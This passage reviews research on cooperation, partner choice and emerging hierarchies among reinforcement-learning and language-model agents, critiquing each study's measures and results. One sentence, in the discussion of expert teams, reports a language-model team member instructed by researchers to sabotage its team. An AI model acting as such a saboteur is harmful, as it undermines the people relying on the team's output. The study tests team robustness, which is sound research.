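Telling agents more about a new partner can raise or lower cooperation, depending on what they learn. In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let 32 agents choose their partners and told some populations whom they were playing. When agents knew a partner's identity but only its last move, fewer than 30% of games ended in mutual cooperation, a much lower share than when they didn't know the identity. Defectors could use the identities to find agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. With a record of five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and knowing identities no longer made a clear difference.

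### Learners on unequal networks

So far, the learners that could choose their partners either started with equal numbers of ties or could pick anyone. In *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, Weng and Lee (2025) gave 50,000 agents an average of four ties each, but a few agents had far more. Each agent learns separately about each neighbour, so it can cooperate with one and defect against another. An agent may replace a tie only if it cooperated and that neighbour defected, and it gets the chance every 1, 100 or 10,000 rounds.

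Each agent earns a reward of 1 from mutual cooperation, and a single number, $D$, sets both the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and the loss from being exploited. When agents could rewire every round, more than 90% of moves were cooperative for most values of $D$ up to about 0.18. Cooperation fell sharply when they could rewire only every 100 rounds, especially with $D$ above 0.15. It partly recovered when they could rewire only every 10,000 rounds, but only for low $D$.

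This resembles the V-shaped pattern in Fan and colleagues' results, but sparse networks can't explain it here, because agents replace the ties they cut and the average stays at four ties per agent. Weng and Lee suggest instead that hubs slowly build up good ties when rewiring is rare. Very slow partner change may therefore help for different reasons in the two models.

When rewiring happened every round, the hubs ended up cooperating almost completely, and defecting hubs were much more likely to start cooperating than cooperating hubs were to stop. This effect vanished when rewiring happened every 100 rounds and partly returned when it happened every 10,000. Imitation caused the effect in Zimmermann and colleagues' model, but it cannot be the cause here because these agents do not copy each other.

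Weng and Lee describe the hubs as anchors that stabilise cooperation, but cooperation could also produce the hubs. Under a fixed rule, agents that mostly cooperate look for new partners who cooperate, and agents that mostly defect look for defectors. Cooperators therefore attract ties from other cooperators and may become hubs as a result. Perc and Szolnoki warn against this kind of rule because it helps cooperators find each other. Cooperation does not depend entirely on the rule, since at $D = 0.18$, agents that learned when to leave but got random new partners still cooperated at a high rate, except around 100 rounds.

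Weng and Lee print a sample of learned estimates that imply the opposite of the behaviour they report, perhaps because the rows are mislabelled. An agent with these estimates would defect in every situation and leave a partner after mutual cooperation. Weng and Lee also don't report whether the same agents remained hubs, so their results concern what hubs do in a network that was unequal from the start.

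### A hierarchy without partner choice

Learners can also form a hierarchy when they have no choice of partners. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three agents to push a box past obstacles to a target. They measured how strongly each agent's actions depended on the positions and speeds of the other two. The leader was the agent that the others depended on most, relative to how much it depended on them. This is a form of directed order, in which influence runs mostly one way.

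In the first example, the agent that started closest to the box led for the first 12 of 50 steps, while the team pushed the box straight up. A second agent led while the team steered the box between two obstacles and turned left, and then the first agent took over again. When the researchers moved the target to the right, the third agent led during the turn. The agents had finished training by then, so the change in the task caused the change in leadership.

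The random starting values of the agents' neural networks also mattered. Chen and colleagues ran each task with six sets of starting values. In the first task, one agent led throughout in three of the six runs, and the leader changed in the other three. A single training run would therefore be weak evidence about whether this kind of team tends to have a permanent leader.

The measure also makes a hierarchy easy to find. The three scores always add up to zero, and any difference between them counts as a hierarchy, so there is a leader unless all three are exactly equal. Who leads and for how long is therefore more informative than whether anyone does. Even an agent that led throughout did not have to work to keep its followers, because the other two could not leave the team or replace the leader.

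## Language-model agents that play social dilemmas and rewire their ties

Unlike reinforcement learners, language-model agents usually have no mechanism that changes their behaviour when they earn more or less than expected. A few experiments have let language models choose partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, known as social dilemmas. Cooperation depended heavily on the model and on the wording of its instructions. In the largest experiment, cooperators formed a dense cluster and excluded defectors, but the researchers did not check whether the same agents stayed the best connected.

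### What a strategy is for a language model

A language model chooses its move in response to a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The prompt usually contains the rules and the results of earlier rounds, and sometimes a goal. The move also depends on tendencies the model acquired in training. An agent may react to its past payoffs if the prompt lists them, but the model does not change during the game, so a move that earned a high payoff does not automatically become more likely. An agent can therefore keep cooperating at a loss, or keep defecting after all its partners have left.

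Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found strong habits of this kind in five models. Six copies of one model each start with 40 units and put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's savings. When the risk of a catastrophe is zero, contributing only costs money, yet four of the five models contributed. Huynh and colleagues then added an instruction that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, which changed the average contributions at zero risk:

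| Model | No goal in the prompt | Own payoff as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The instruction did not make most models weigh the risk. At a risk of 10%, the group does best if nobody contributes, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still gave about 20 units each, an equal share of the target. A very cautious player might do the same. However, when Huynh and colleagues asked both models under the original prompt which option had the higher average payoff, they mostly answered correctly, but this hardly changed their contributions.

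The history in an agent's prompt can affect its behaviour as much as its goal does. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into groups with arbitrary names and had them share points. When the history came from the agents' own earlier choices, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. When Chen substituted an invented history in which each group favoured its own members, the same model gave its own group 5.6 more of the 10 points than it gave the other group. The model had kept splitting evenly in the first case because agents that open with an even split then see a history of even splits.

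Language-model agents do not copy successful strategies on their own, so researchers who want those strategies to spread have to add a rule for it. Huynh and colleagues calculated which model would take over if agents tended to copy others with higher earnings. At moderate and high risk, Qwen3-235B, which contributed less than the models it played with, would take over a population of six. In a population of 30, it would be Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its share. deCurto and deZarza (2026) concluded that evolutionary update rules were essential for coordination to emerge in their societies of up to 80 language-model agents. Such a rule could represent users who switch to whichever model earns more.

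### Eight agents that keep, cut and add ties

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 workshop paper, studies small language models that can change their network as they play. Eight agents start with $1 each and play for 16 rounds. In each round, an agent either cooperates, which costs it $0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour $0.10, or defects, which costs nothing. The software then picks one of the agent's neighbours or a stranger at random. The agent sees the other's last move and decides whether to keep or cut the tie if the other is a neighbour, or whether to form one if it is a stranger.

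The agents ran on four freely available models: Llama3, Mistral, Gemma3 and Phi3. In some groups all eight used the same model, while in mixed groups each model ran two agents. Fardnia and colleagues used three kinds of starting network. Watts–Strogatz networks consist mostly of ties between near neighbours, with a few shortcuts. Barabási–Albert networks grow by preferential attachment, and Erdős–Rényi networks have ties placed at random. The mixed groups produced these results:

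| | Watts–Strogatz | Barabási–Albert | Erdős–Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, Mistral | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperation, Llama3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Cooperation, Gemma3 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Cooperation, Phi3 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Cooperation, all agents | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Ties per agent at the start | 6.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Ties per agent at the end | 6.5 | 5.75 | 5 |

Cooperation depended much more on the model than on the network. Mistral's cooperation rate was at least 63 percentage points higher than Phi3's on every network, while overall cooperation differed by only ten points between networks. Fardnia and colleagues credit the random network with improving cooperation, perhaps because it lets agents interact more broadly. But this network also started with the fewest ties, so agents gave up less per round by cooperating, and nearly all of the improvement over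 the Watts–Strogatz network came from Gemma3.

Cooperation also depended on the prompt. It averaged 0.93 when the instructions were to maximise society's wealth, 0.89 when they were to maximise the agent's own wealth, and 0.65 when they gave no goal. The higher cooperation with a selfish goal than with no goal is surprising, since a selfish goal reduced contributions in Huynh and colleagues' game at zero risk. One possible reason is that cooperating here can help an agent keep its partners, whereas contributing at zero risk brings no benefit. Running the same prompts on a fixed network would have tested this, but Fardnia and colleagues did not do so. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), which also simulates public-goods games on changing networks, reports that some models are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with no consistent pattern across model families.

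Cooperation this high would be hard to explain by imitation on a fixed network. Help gives the recipient twice what the helper gives up. Under the rule that Santos and colleagues cite, that ratio would have to exceed the average number of ties per agent, which ranged from 2.5 to 6.5, for cooperation to have a chance of spreading from a lone cooperator. Partner choice could explain some of the extra cooperation, but Mistral's general tendency to cooperate probably explains more, since it cooperated almost all the time even in groups where Phi3 mostly defected.

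#### Why a dense network has no room for hubs

Eight agents can have at most 28 ties between them. By the end, the mixed groups had on average 26 ties on the Watts–Strogatz network, 23 on the Barabási–Albert network and 20 on the random one. In an eight-agent network with 26 ties, the variance of degree divided by the mean cannot exceed 0.08. With 20 ties it can reach 0.75, but only if one agent has no ties at all. Even that is below the value of about 1 for a large random network. No agent in a network this dense can be a hub, with far more ties than the average.

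Groups that used only Mistral or only Llama3 also tended to gain ties, while groups that used only Gemma3 lost them. This fits the idea that agents keep cooperators and drop defectors. However, the prompt asked agents to decide on the basis of the other agent's last move, which already pointed them towards such a rule. Fardnia and colleagues also report only average numbers of ties, not whether the Phi3 agents in mixed groups lost partners or whether the same agents stayed best connected.

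Even with those figures, eight agents are too few to show whether a large population would develop hubs, and 16 rounds are too few to show whether a leader keeps its position for long. The models are also small and old, and newer ones can behave very differently. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas played only once, and all six defected throughout. The near-perfect cooperation of Mistral and Llama3 is therefore weak evidence about what current models would do, especially when they have a selfish goal.

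### Reputation and the exclusion of defectors

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system that gives agents more information about each other than just their last move. Its 20 agents all run on GPT-4o mini and start without ties. Some have descriptions that make them care about the group, and others have descriptions that make them selfish. One of the three games is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the file-swapping payoffs.

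After two agents meet, four things happen:

1. Each agent writes a short assessment of the other, with a score from −1 to 1, and updates it after later meetings.
2. Each agent also writes an assessment of how others probably see it.
3. An agent that is pleased or annoyed with its partner can gossip about it to a third agent, which then updates its own assessment.
4. Each agent decides whether it wants a tie to the other for future games. A listener can cut a tie because of gossip, but it cannot form a tie with an agent it has never met.

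Ren and colleagues ran each game five times and switched off parts of the system to see which of them mattered. In the second game, agents decide whether to join an energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor trusts another agent to share the profits as agreed. The table gives the rates of cooperation over the last five rounds:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
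| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation clearly accounted for the difference, and gossip added little. The selfish and unselfish descriptions cannot explain the gap between the first and last rows if both versions used the same mix of agents. The descriptions may still have helped cooperation start, and Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise RepuNet in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* for including altruistic agents from the beginning.

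It is less clear how much partner choice contributed. Cooperation collapsed among agents that could form ties but had no reputations, so the freedom to form ties was not enough on its own. However, Ren and colleagues did not test agents that had reputations but could not choose their partners. Reputation could have worked by letting agents avoid defectors, or by reminding each agent, through its assessment of itself, that others were judging it.

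#### Who ended up with ties

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents without reputations formed only a few loose ties. With reputations, the cooperators gradually formed a dense cluster, and defectors with low scores ended up outside it. The other two games also ended with a cluster of well-regarded agents. These descriptions come from snapshots of one run per game, and Ren and colleagues did not measure how unequally ties were distributed among agents.

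A cluster like this can score high on hub concentration without containing a hub. Suppose 16 of the 20 agents all have ties to each other and the other four have none. The average number of ties is 12 and the variance is 36, so the ratio of variance to average is 3, well above that of a random network. But the 16 connected agents have 15 ties each, so none of them is a hub. The score is high because they have more ties than the four isolated agents, and calling them leaders would be misleading.

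In the energy-saving game, about 90% of gossip was positive, and the agents that others talked about most had the best reputations. But praise could not bring an agent new partners directly, because listeners could not form ties with agents they had never met. If they could, gossip might raise a few agents above the rest, since a well-known agent could gain ties faster than an equally cooperative agent that nobody talked about, much as in preferential attachment.

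### Gossip among strangers and the choice to leave

Zhu and colleagues studied gossip without partner choice. In their game, the software pairs agents at random, and no two agents meet more than once. One agent can give up some of its own payoff to help the other, which then posts a message about it that everyone can read. The agents' instructions are to maximise their own long-term payoff.

In games with no fixed end, the four models that Zhu and colleagues classify as reasoning models never helped without gossip, but helped in 69% to 100% of cases with it. Gossip raised the rate for GPT-4o mini, which they class as a chat model, from 36% to 99%. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as game theory predicts for selfish players. These models responded to incentives much more than the models in Huynh and colleagues' game did, perhaps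 partly because Zhu and colleagues always included a selfish goal in the instructions.

No agent can cut a tie in this game, so when Zhu and colleagues write that the agents "ostracise" defectors, they mean that the others stop helping an agent that keeps defecting. Language models can therefore cooperate without partner choice if they can find out what a stranger has done before. The need to learn about strangers may also explain why gossip mattered so much here and so little in RepuNet, where agents could return to partners they had already judged for themselves.

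Tewolde and colleagues tested reputation in a similar way, by giving agents new partners each round along with a record of what those partners had done. They compared reputation with three other arrangements: repeated games, contracts that attach payments to certain moves, and mediators that choose moves for agents that ask them to. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Cooperation in repeated games fell sharply when the co-players varied. A mediator has authority, but agents know its full plan in advance and can always choose their own moves.

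Chen's experiments let newer models leave their group for another, but not choose individual partners. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated some of the tests on three Claude models. In one experiment, agents shared points for ten rounds and were then offered a free move to another group, which could be much richer or poorer than their own. No agent accepted on eight of the 15 OpenAI models, and at most 10% did on six others. Agents usually explained that they stayed because members of their group had treated them well.

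In another experiment, two members of an agent's own group repeatedly mistreated it while the rest went along with it. The agent could then give up 3 of its 10 points to leave the group. On 14 of the 15 models, between 92% and 100% of agents did so. On 13 models, no agent did so when there had been no mistreatment. This behavior is close to Out-for-Tat applied to a group.

The refusals also suggest that wealth alone might not draw agents into a few rich groups. But staying may simply have been sensible, because an agent that moved kept its own wealth and gained none of the new group's, and rich agents favoured members of their own group less than poor agents did.

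All the GPT-4o mini agents accepted an invitation from the richest other group, compared with at most 3% of agents on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Since RepuNet's agents also ran on GPT-4o mini, they may have changed their ties more readily than agents on newer models would. Groups of newer agents might keep their members longer, which would make positions more stable but could make it harder for newcomers to find partners.

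### When group totals match people's but individuals do not

People are the obvious benchmark for these simulations. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language models repeat the 2012 experiment with Spanish students on a grid and on a network where some players had more ties than others. As in the original, ties stayed fixed in the main condition and changed after every round in the control, in the same random sequence. The agents never chose their partners, so the results show how they played, but not how they would have built a network.

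Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make it less likely that a model would recognise the game from its training. They tried nine models on the grid and picked the one whose overall cooperation came closest to the students', a version of Llama 4. As with the students, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and it was similar on both networks. The model's average cooperation was 29% on the grid, compared with 37% for the students, and 31% on the unequal network, compared with 41%.

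The individual agents were less like people. On the grid, the share of rounds in which a player cooperated had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among students and 7 among agents. When ties changed at random, the standard deviations for students and agents were 21 and 5 points. On the unequal network with fixed ties, they were 16 and 15 points.

The agents also often responded more strongly than the students to how many neighbours had cooperated. On the grid, after defecting, they responded to this number in the opposite direction from the students. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought the results closer to the students' in some comparisons, but the remaining agents still did not follow human-like rules.

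A matching total is weak evidence because many different kinds of individual can produce it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also selected Llama 4 for its total on the grid, so the match there partly resulted from that choice. Differences between individuals may not matter much when ties are fixed, but they can determine the outcome once agents choose their partners.

The same overall cooperation rate can lead to a lasting division between insiders and outsiders, or to constant turnover. Suppose 40% of the agents in one population always cooperate and the rest always defect, while every agent in another population cooperates at random in 40% of rounds. In both populations, agents leave any partner that has just defected. In the first, two cooperators who find each other stay together permanently, and defectors lose every partner after one round. In the second, both partners cooperate in only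 16% of rounds, so the average tie lasts about 1.2 rounds and no agent can hold a position for long.

Other comparisons have found similar gaps between models and people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that eight of 11 models contributed about as much as people in the first round of a public-goods game. People's contributions usually decline in later rounds, but the models' did not. So a simulation that matches people at the start could still be wrong about which ties survive.

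*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested smaller open models and found the difference between people and models that is most relevant to partner choice. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than when their partners kept changing. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both cases or cooperated more when partners changed. People value keeping the same partner partly because it makes cooperation more likely, so agents built on these models would have less reason to keep one.

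## Language-model agents that choose their collaborators

The language-model agents in the previous section could often judge a partner by how it had played. An agent looking for help with a task may know much less about its candidates, perhaps only their names, the models they run on and how many others already deal with them. With so little information, language models tend to choose partners that are already popular, so hubs can form even if no agent has earned its position. In one experiment, agents on a weaker model gained more influence than agents on a stronger one because of the roles in their prompts. No agent could cut a tie, so it is unclear whether the weaker agents would have kept that influence otherwise.

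### Popular partners, similar partners and friends of friends

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, tested language models for three preferences that shape human networks: for well-connected partners, for similar partners and for friends of friends. To test the first, they added 200 agents to a network one at a time. Each newcomer saw the existing agents and their ties, then chose a partner. All the models chose well-connected agents more often than chance would predict. This pattern is called preferential attachment. The classic growth model imposes it as a rule, but here it came from the agents' own choices.

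GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred well-connected agents more strongly than older models did, and tended to pick the best-connected one, which produces a network close to a star. The other models did the same when given only each candidate's number of ties.

Names can also create hubs, because language models favour some names over others regardless of who bears them, as De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) found in *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*. When agents kept their names and could see how many friends each agent had, the network became a hub with spokes. When the researchers reshuffled the names, the network followed a power law, with a few large hubs and many small ones, if agents could see the friend counts, and looked random if they couldn't.

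To compare the three preferences, Papachristou and Yuan used real networks: Facebook friendships at three American colleges, phone calls in Andorra, and calls and texts within a company. They removed one of a person's contacts and gave a language model a list of five or 15 candidates that included the missing contact. The model, playing that person, picked one. The researchers then assumed that the probability of picking candidate $j$ follows

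$$P(j) \propto d_j^{\,\theta_P}\, w_j^{\,\theta_S}\, c_j^{\,\theta_F}$$

and looked for the exponents that best fitted the choices. Here $d_j$ is the candidate's number of ties, $w_j$ the number of attributes it shares with the chooser, and $c_j$ the number of contacts they have in common, all rescaled to comparable ranges. An exponent of zero means that the model ignores a factor, and a negative one means that it prefers candidates with less of it. Two of the five models had these exponents:

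| Network | Model | Popularity | Similarity | Shared contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College (Caltech) | GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| College (Caltech) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Phone calls | GPT-4o mini | 0.54 | 3.47 | −0.09 |
| Phone calls | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 1.94 | −0.15 |
| Company | GPT-4o mini | 1.38 | −0.85 | 0.87 |
| Company | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | −2.44 | 1.13 |

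Similarity was the strongest preference for nearly every model on the college and phone networks. On the college network, doubling a candidate's similarity made GPT-4o mini 4.4 times as likely to choose it over an otherwise identical candidate, compared with 1.3 times for doubling its popularity.

In the company, the preference for similarity reversed, because agents playing subordinates wanted contact with managers. Papachristou and Yuan call this reversed preference the company's strongest in the journal version, *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs* (2025), but in the 2024 figures, popularity has the larger exponent for three of the five models. De Marzo and colleagues associate a power law with a popularity exponent of 1. The popularity exponents are all below 0.5 in the college networks but range from 0.42 to 1.38 in the company, so hubs seem more likely in a workplace than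 among friends.

The researchers also gave 203 people similar choices between three candidates. The models ranked the three preferences in the same order as people did, but the models' answers varied less. Agents built on one model might therefore choose the same partners more often than people would.

These experiments show which candidates language models approach after reading their profiles. Because the candidates never do any work, the experiments don't show whether the models would stay with them after seeing how they perform.

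### A network built from requests for attention

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use two tasks that give agents a reason to collaborate. In one, agents answer a question about a passage from a book, but each has only one of five snippets of the text. In the other, they debate a question whose best answer combines five pieces of evidence. Each network contains two types of agent, which differ in their underlying model, the role their prompt assigns, or both.

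A network starts with two agents of each type and no ties, and then goes through 100 steps:

1. In about half of the steps, a coordinating program adds a new agent, which is equally likely to be of either type.
2. The program picks three pairs, each with a proposer and a receiver. A new agent is either the proposer in all three pairs or the receiver in all three.
3. Each proposer writes a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it.
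4. The receiver either rejects the proposal or grants the proposer some attention, in the form of up to 100 tokens of text, up to three extra rounds of communication and a level of reasoning effort from zero to three.
5. The program rescales the grants so that every step adds the same total to the network, and then adds them to any existing ties between the same agents.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy describe a testbed with 100 agents, but with these settings a network ends with about 54. The weight of a tie can grow but never shrink.

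#### Who gets to make a proposal

Receivers decide how much to grant, but they don't decide whom to hear from. The program first draws the proposer's type, and the odds rise with the attention that type has already gained. It then picks a random agent of that type. With the default settings, the probability of drawing type $R$ is

$$P(R) = \frac{D_R + 1.5\,N_R}{D + 1.5\,N}$$

where $D_R$ is the attention that type $R$ has gained so far, added up over tokens, rounds and reasoning effort, and $N_R$ is its number of agents. $D$ and $N$ are the totals for both types. Suppose there are 30 agents after 50 steps, half of each type, and type $R$ has 70% of the attention. The program then draws 65% of proposers from type $R$. It draws receivers in a similar way, according to how much attention their type has granted.

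Zhang and Krishnamurthy justify this rule by arguing that people don't see everyone they could deal with, and that showing every agent to every other at each step would use a lot of resources and cause a lot of redundant communication. The rule seems realistic for any system where a directory or search tool lists popular agents first. But it also builds in some of the preferential attachment that the experiment reports. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the hierarchy results from both the rule and the agents' decisions.

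A simple calculation can separate the effect of the rule from that of the agents' own preferences. If receivers are equally generous to both types, any early lead fades until each type has about half of the attention, because new agents of both types arrive equally often. If receivers grant one type 1.5 times as much as the other, the favoured type ends up with about 62% of the attention under the actual rule. It would end up with about 55% if the program drew both types equally often, and 60% if the program also skipped the rescaling, which gives every new proposer the same total however persuasive it is. The rule therefore amplifies a preference that the agents already have, but does not create one.

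It also favours types rather than individuals. A popular agent is no more likely to make the next proposal than an unpopular one of the same type, so its popularity helps all agents of that type equally. In ordinary preferential attachment, the popular agent itself would benefit.

### Why the shares settle

Let $\theta_t$ be a type's share of all the attention granted up to step $t$, and $\Delta_{t+1}$ its share of the attention granted in the next step. Then

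$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,(\Delta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

Each step closes $1/(t+1)$ of the gap between a type's old share of attention and its share in that step. If a type has 50% of the attention after nine steps and gets 80% in the tenth, its share rises to 53%. Getting 80% in the hundredth step would raise a 50% share only to 50.3%.

This is the formula for a running average, so in any network that only adds weight, shares change more and more slowly and can hide a change in the agents' behaviour. If a type has 70% of the attention after 100 steps, but other agents then lose interest and give it only 20% in each new step, it will still have more than half of the total for another 66 steps.

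Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that the shares converge to fixed values, under three assumptions:

- Each step adds a limited amount of attention.
- The expected split of new attention depends only on the current shares and the fixed settings.
- The resulting process has a single equilibrium, which it approaches from any starting point.

The rescaling ensures that the limit on attention holds. The assumption about the expected split would fail if agents learned from experience which partners were reliable, because they might then react differently to the same shares.

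The claim about stability depends most on the assumption that there is a single stable equilibrium, which comes close to assuming the result. The proof then mainly has to show that random fluctuations average out. According to Zhang and Krishnamurthy, such an equilibrium is guaranteed if a certain number is below 1, but with their default settings the number is at least 1.6. Their condition therefore does not establish a single equilibrium for their own experiments, though there may still be only one, as there is when agents have no preference between the types.

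They also tested how well the theory predicts the shares. They trained a small model to predict the size of each grant from how well the proposer's information fitted the receiver's needs, and then used its average predictions to calculate how the shares would develop over 100 steps. The table shows the errors relative to the actual shares, averaged over 50 cases:

| Types in the network | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
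|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 13.2% | 11.0% |

With a mean absolute error of 10%, the prediction for a type with half of the attention would typically be off by about five percentage points. But some predictions must have been much worse, because the mean squared error would be only 1% if every prediction had been off by exactly 10%. These figures are also hard to judge without a simpler forecast for comparison, since shares barely move late in a run and even a crude forecast might do well.

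### Stronger models and favoured roles

Zhang and Krishnamurthy measure the influence of an agent or type by dividing the attention it has received by the attention it has granted. A value above 1 means it has received more than it has granted. This ratio is closer to a measure of directed order than of hub concentration. An agent that has received two units of attention and granted one has an influence of 2, while a hub that has received 20 and granted 20 has an influence of 1.

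In most comparisons, one type clearly gained more influence than the other:

| Difference between the types | More influence | Less influence |
|---|---|---|
| Model, same family | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Model, different families | GPT | Llama |
| | Gemini | Qwen |
| | Grok | Mistral |
| Role, same model | Explainer | Verifier |
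| | Comprehensive Analyst | Selective Analyst |
| | Proponent | Opponent |

When only the models differed, agents running the stronger one usually gained more influence, though the size of their lead varied with the task and the pair of models. Agents with the same model but different roles also ended up with unequal influence. Zhang and Krishnamurthy then gave the less influential role the stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. The other role usually kept its lead despite its weaker model, a result they call a glass-ceiling effect.

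Part of the stronger models' success may come from their names. Each receiver's prompt includes the proposer's model and role, along with an instruction to decide based on reliability. A receiver could favour GPT-4.1 because it has read that GPT-4.1 is good, even if the proposal is no better than one from GPT-4.1 mini. Labels do seem to influence language models. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites studies in which high-status personas made agents more persuasive, and in which an explicit ranking of agents by reliability changed who influenced whom. Hiding the model names would show how much of the effect comes from the proposals themselves. Model names can't explain why agents in a favoured role stayed ahead when they ran on a weaker model, since receivers could see which model each proposer used.

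There is less evidence about individual agents. Zhang and Krishnamurthy show how influence was distributed among them at the end of a run, but not whether the same agents had been ahead earlier. They also report that a few agents had far more ties than would be expected in a random network, but the random network they use for comparison has all its agents from the start. In a growing network, older agents have had more chances to form ties, so some inequality would appear even if every agent chose at random.

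### What prominence does to true and false claims

Influential agents can help or harm the group, depending on the accuracy of what they pass on. To test this, Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. When the more prominent agents were also the more reliable ones, the share of agents with correct answers rose from round to round and the share repeating false claims fell. When the prominent agents were less reliable, the opposite happened. False claims from central agents also spread faster and further than those from agents at the edge of the network.

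All agents in this test ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the difference in reliability must have come from their roles or the information they had. The result shows that an agent in a central position spreads whatever it believes, but not how often agents that choose their own collaborators put an unreliable agent in the centre.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy also tried to weaken the favoured role. Each time an agent in that role received attention from one in the other role, they subtracted a fixed amount, down to a minimum of zero. If they subtract 0.2, for example, attention of 0.5 becomes 0.3 and attention of 0.1 becomes 0. Larger subtractions modestly improved accuracy in the question-answering task and the quality of answers in the debates in networks where the favoured agents were less reliable, but made the results worse in networks where they were more reliable.

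A developer would therefore need to know which agents are reliable before deciding whether to make attention more equal. The experiment also kept the sampling rule, so it does not show what would happen if popular types stopped getting more chances to make proposals.

### Capable agents that others fail to follow

Agents may not follow an expert even when they know who it is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In one task, the team ranked items by how useful they would be after a shipwreck, and one member had the information behind the official ranking. The team's error was 56% larger than the expert's when nobody knew who the expert was, and 59% larger when everyone did.

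In the transcripts, the other members often treated the expert's view as one opinion among several and proposed a compromise, which may explain the gap between team and expert. In two of the three tasks of this kind, teams that compromised more did significantly worse, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. The gap also grew as teams got larger. But because teams compromised, a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

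Knowing which member was the expert helped teams more on ordinary benchmarks. On 100 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the best single model answered 29% correctly. Its team answered 28% correctly, or 36% when members knew who had the most expertise on each question. The team would have reached 47.5% if it had always followed a member with the right answer. Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of this best possible score by 6% to 41% across five sets of questions. But on four of the five sets, teams that knew the expert for each question did better than any single member.

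Every agent in these teams heard all the others, so there was no network to form. The teams show that getting attention is different from changing the outcome. An agent in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's network could receive many tokens and rounds from its partners and still have little effect on their answers.

Agents can also become prominent without any difference in ability. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents that all ran on the same model and worked through large tasks together. Agents chose which earlier claims to develop, dispute or merge, and tended to choose those that had already attracted a lot of activity. In large groups, the most active 10% of participating agents did about 34% of the work. Agents whose claims others took up early stayed central later in the task.

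In this case prominence probably came from an early lead, since the agents started with the same abilities. The agents chose claims rather than partners, and in most conditions the researchers decided who could communicate with whom. But the same process could affect partner choice if agents look for collaborators among those whose work they have already seen.

### What happens when ties can lapse

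So far, the evidence for lasting positions comes from networks where agents could not leave or where leaving made little difference. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), ties could lapse and agents were given no list of possible partners. The 50 agents had no task and could post publicly, send private messages or talk in groups. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point.

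In every run, agents first contacted many others and then concentrated on a few. A pair that had recently started talking had a 57% chance of stopping in any given hour, and a pair that had stopped had a 1.4% chance of resuming. Pairs that had been in contact for seven hours in a row had an 81% chance of staying in contact for another hour. At that rate, even these ties would last only about five more hours on average. The network kept its general shape even though most individual ties ended.

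Still, pairs that became close in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict. Similar personalities did little to explain who paired up, and agents did not favour others from the same region. A better predictor of a lasting tie was whether the two agents expressed similar and unusually strong emotions or traits when they first talked.

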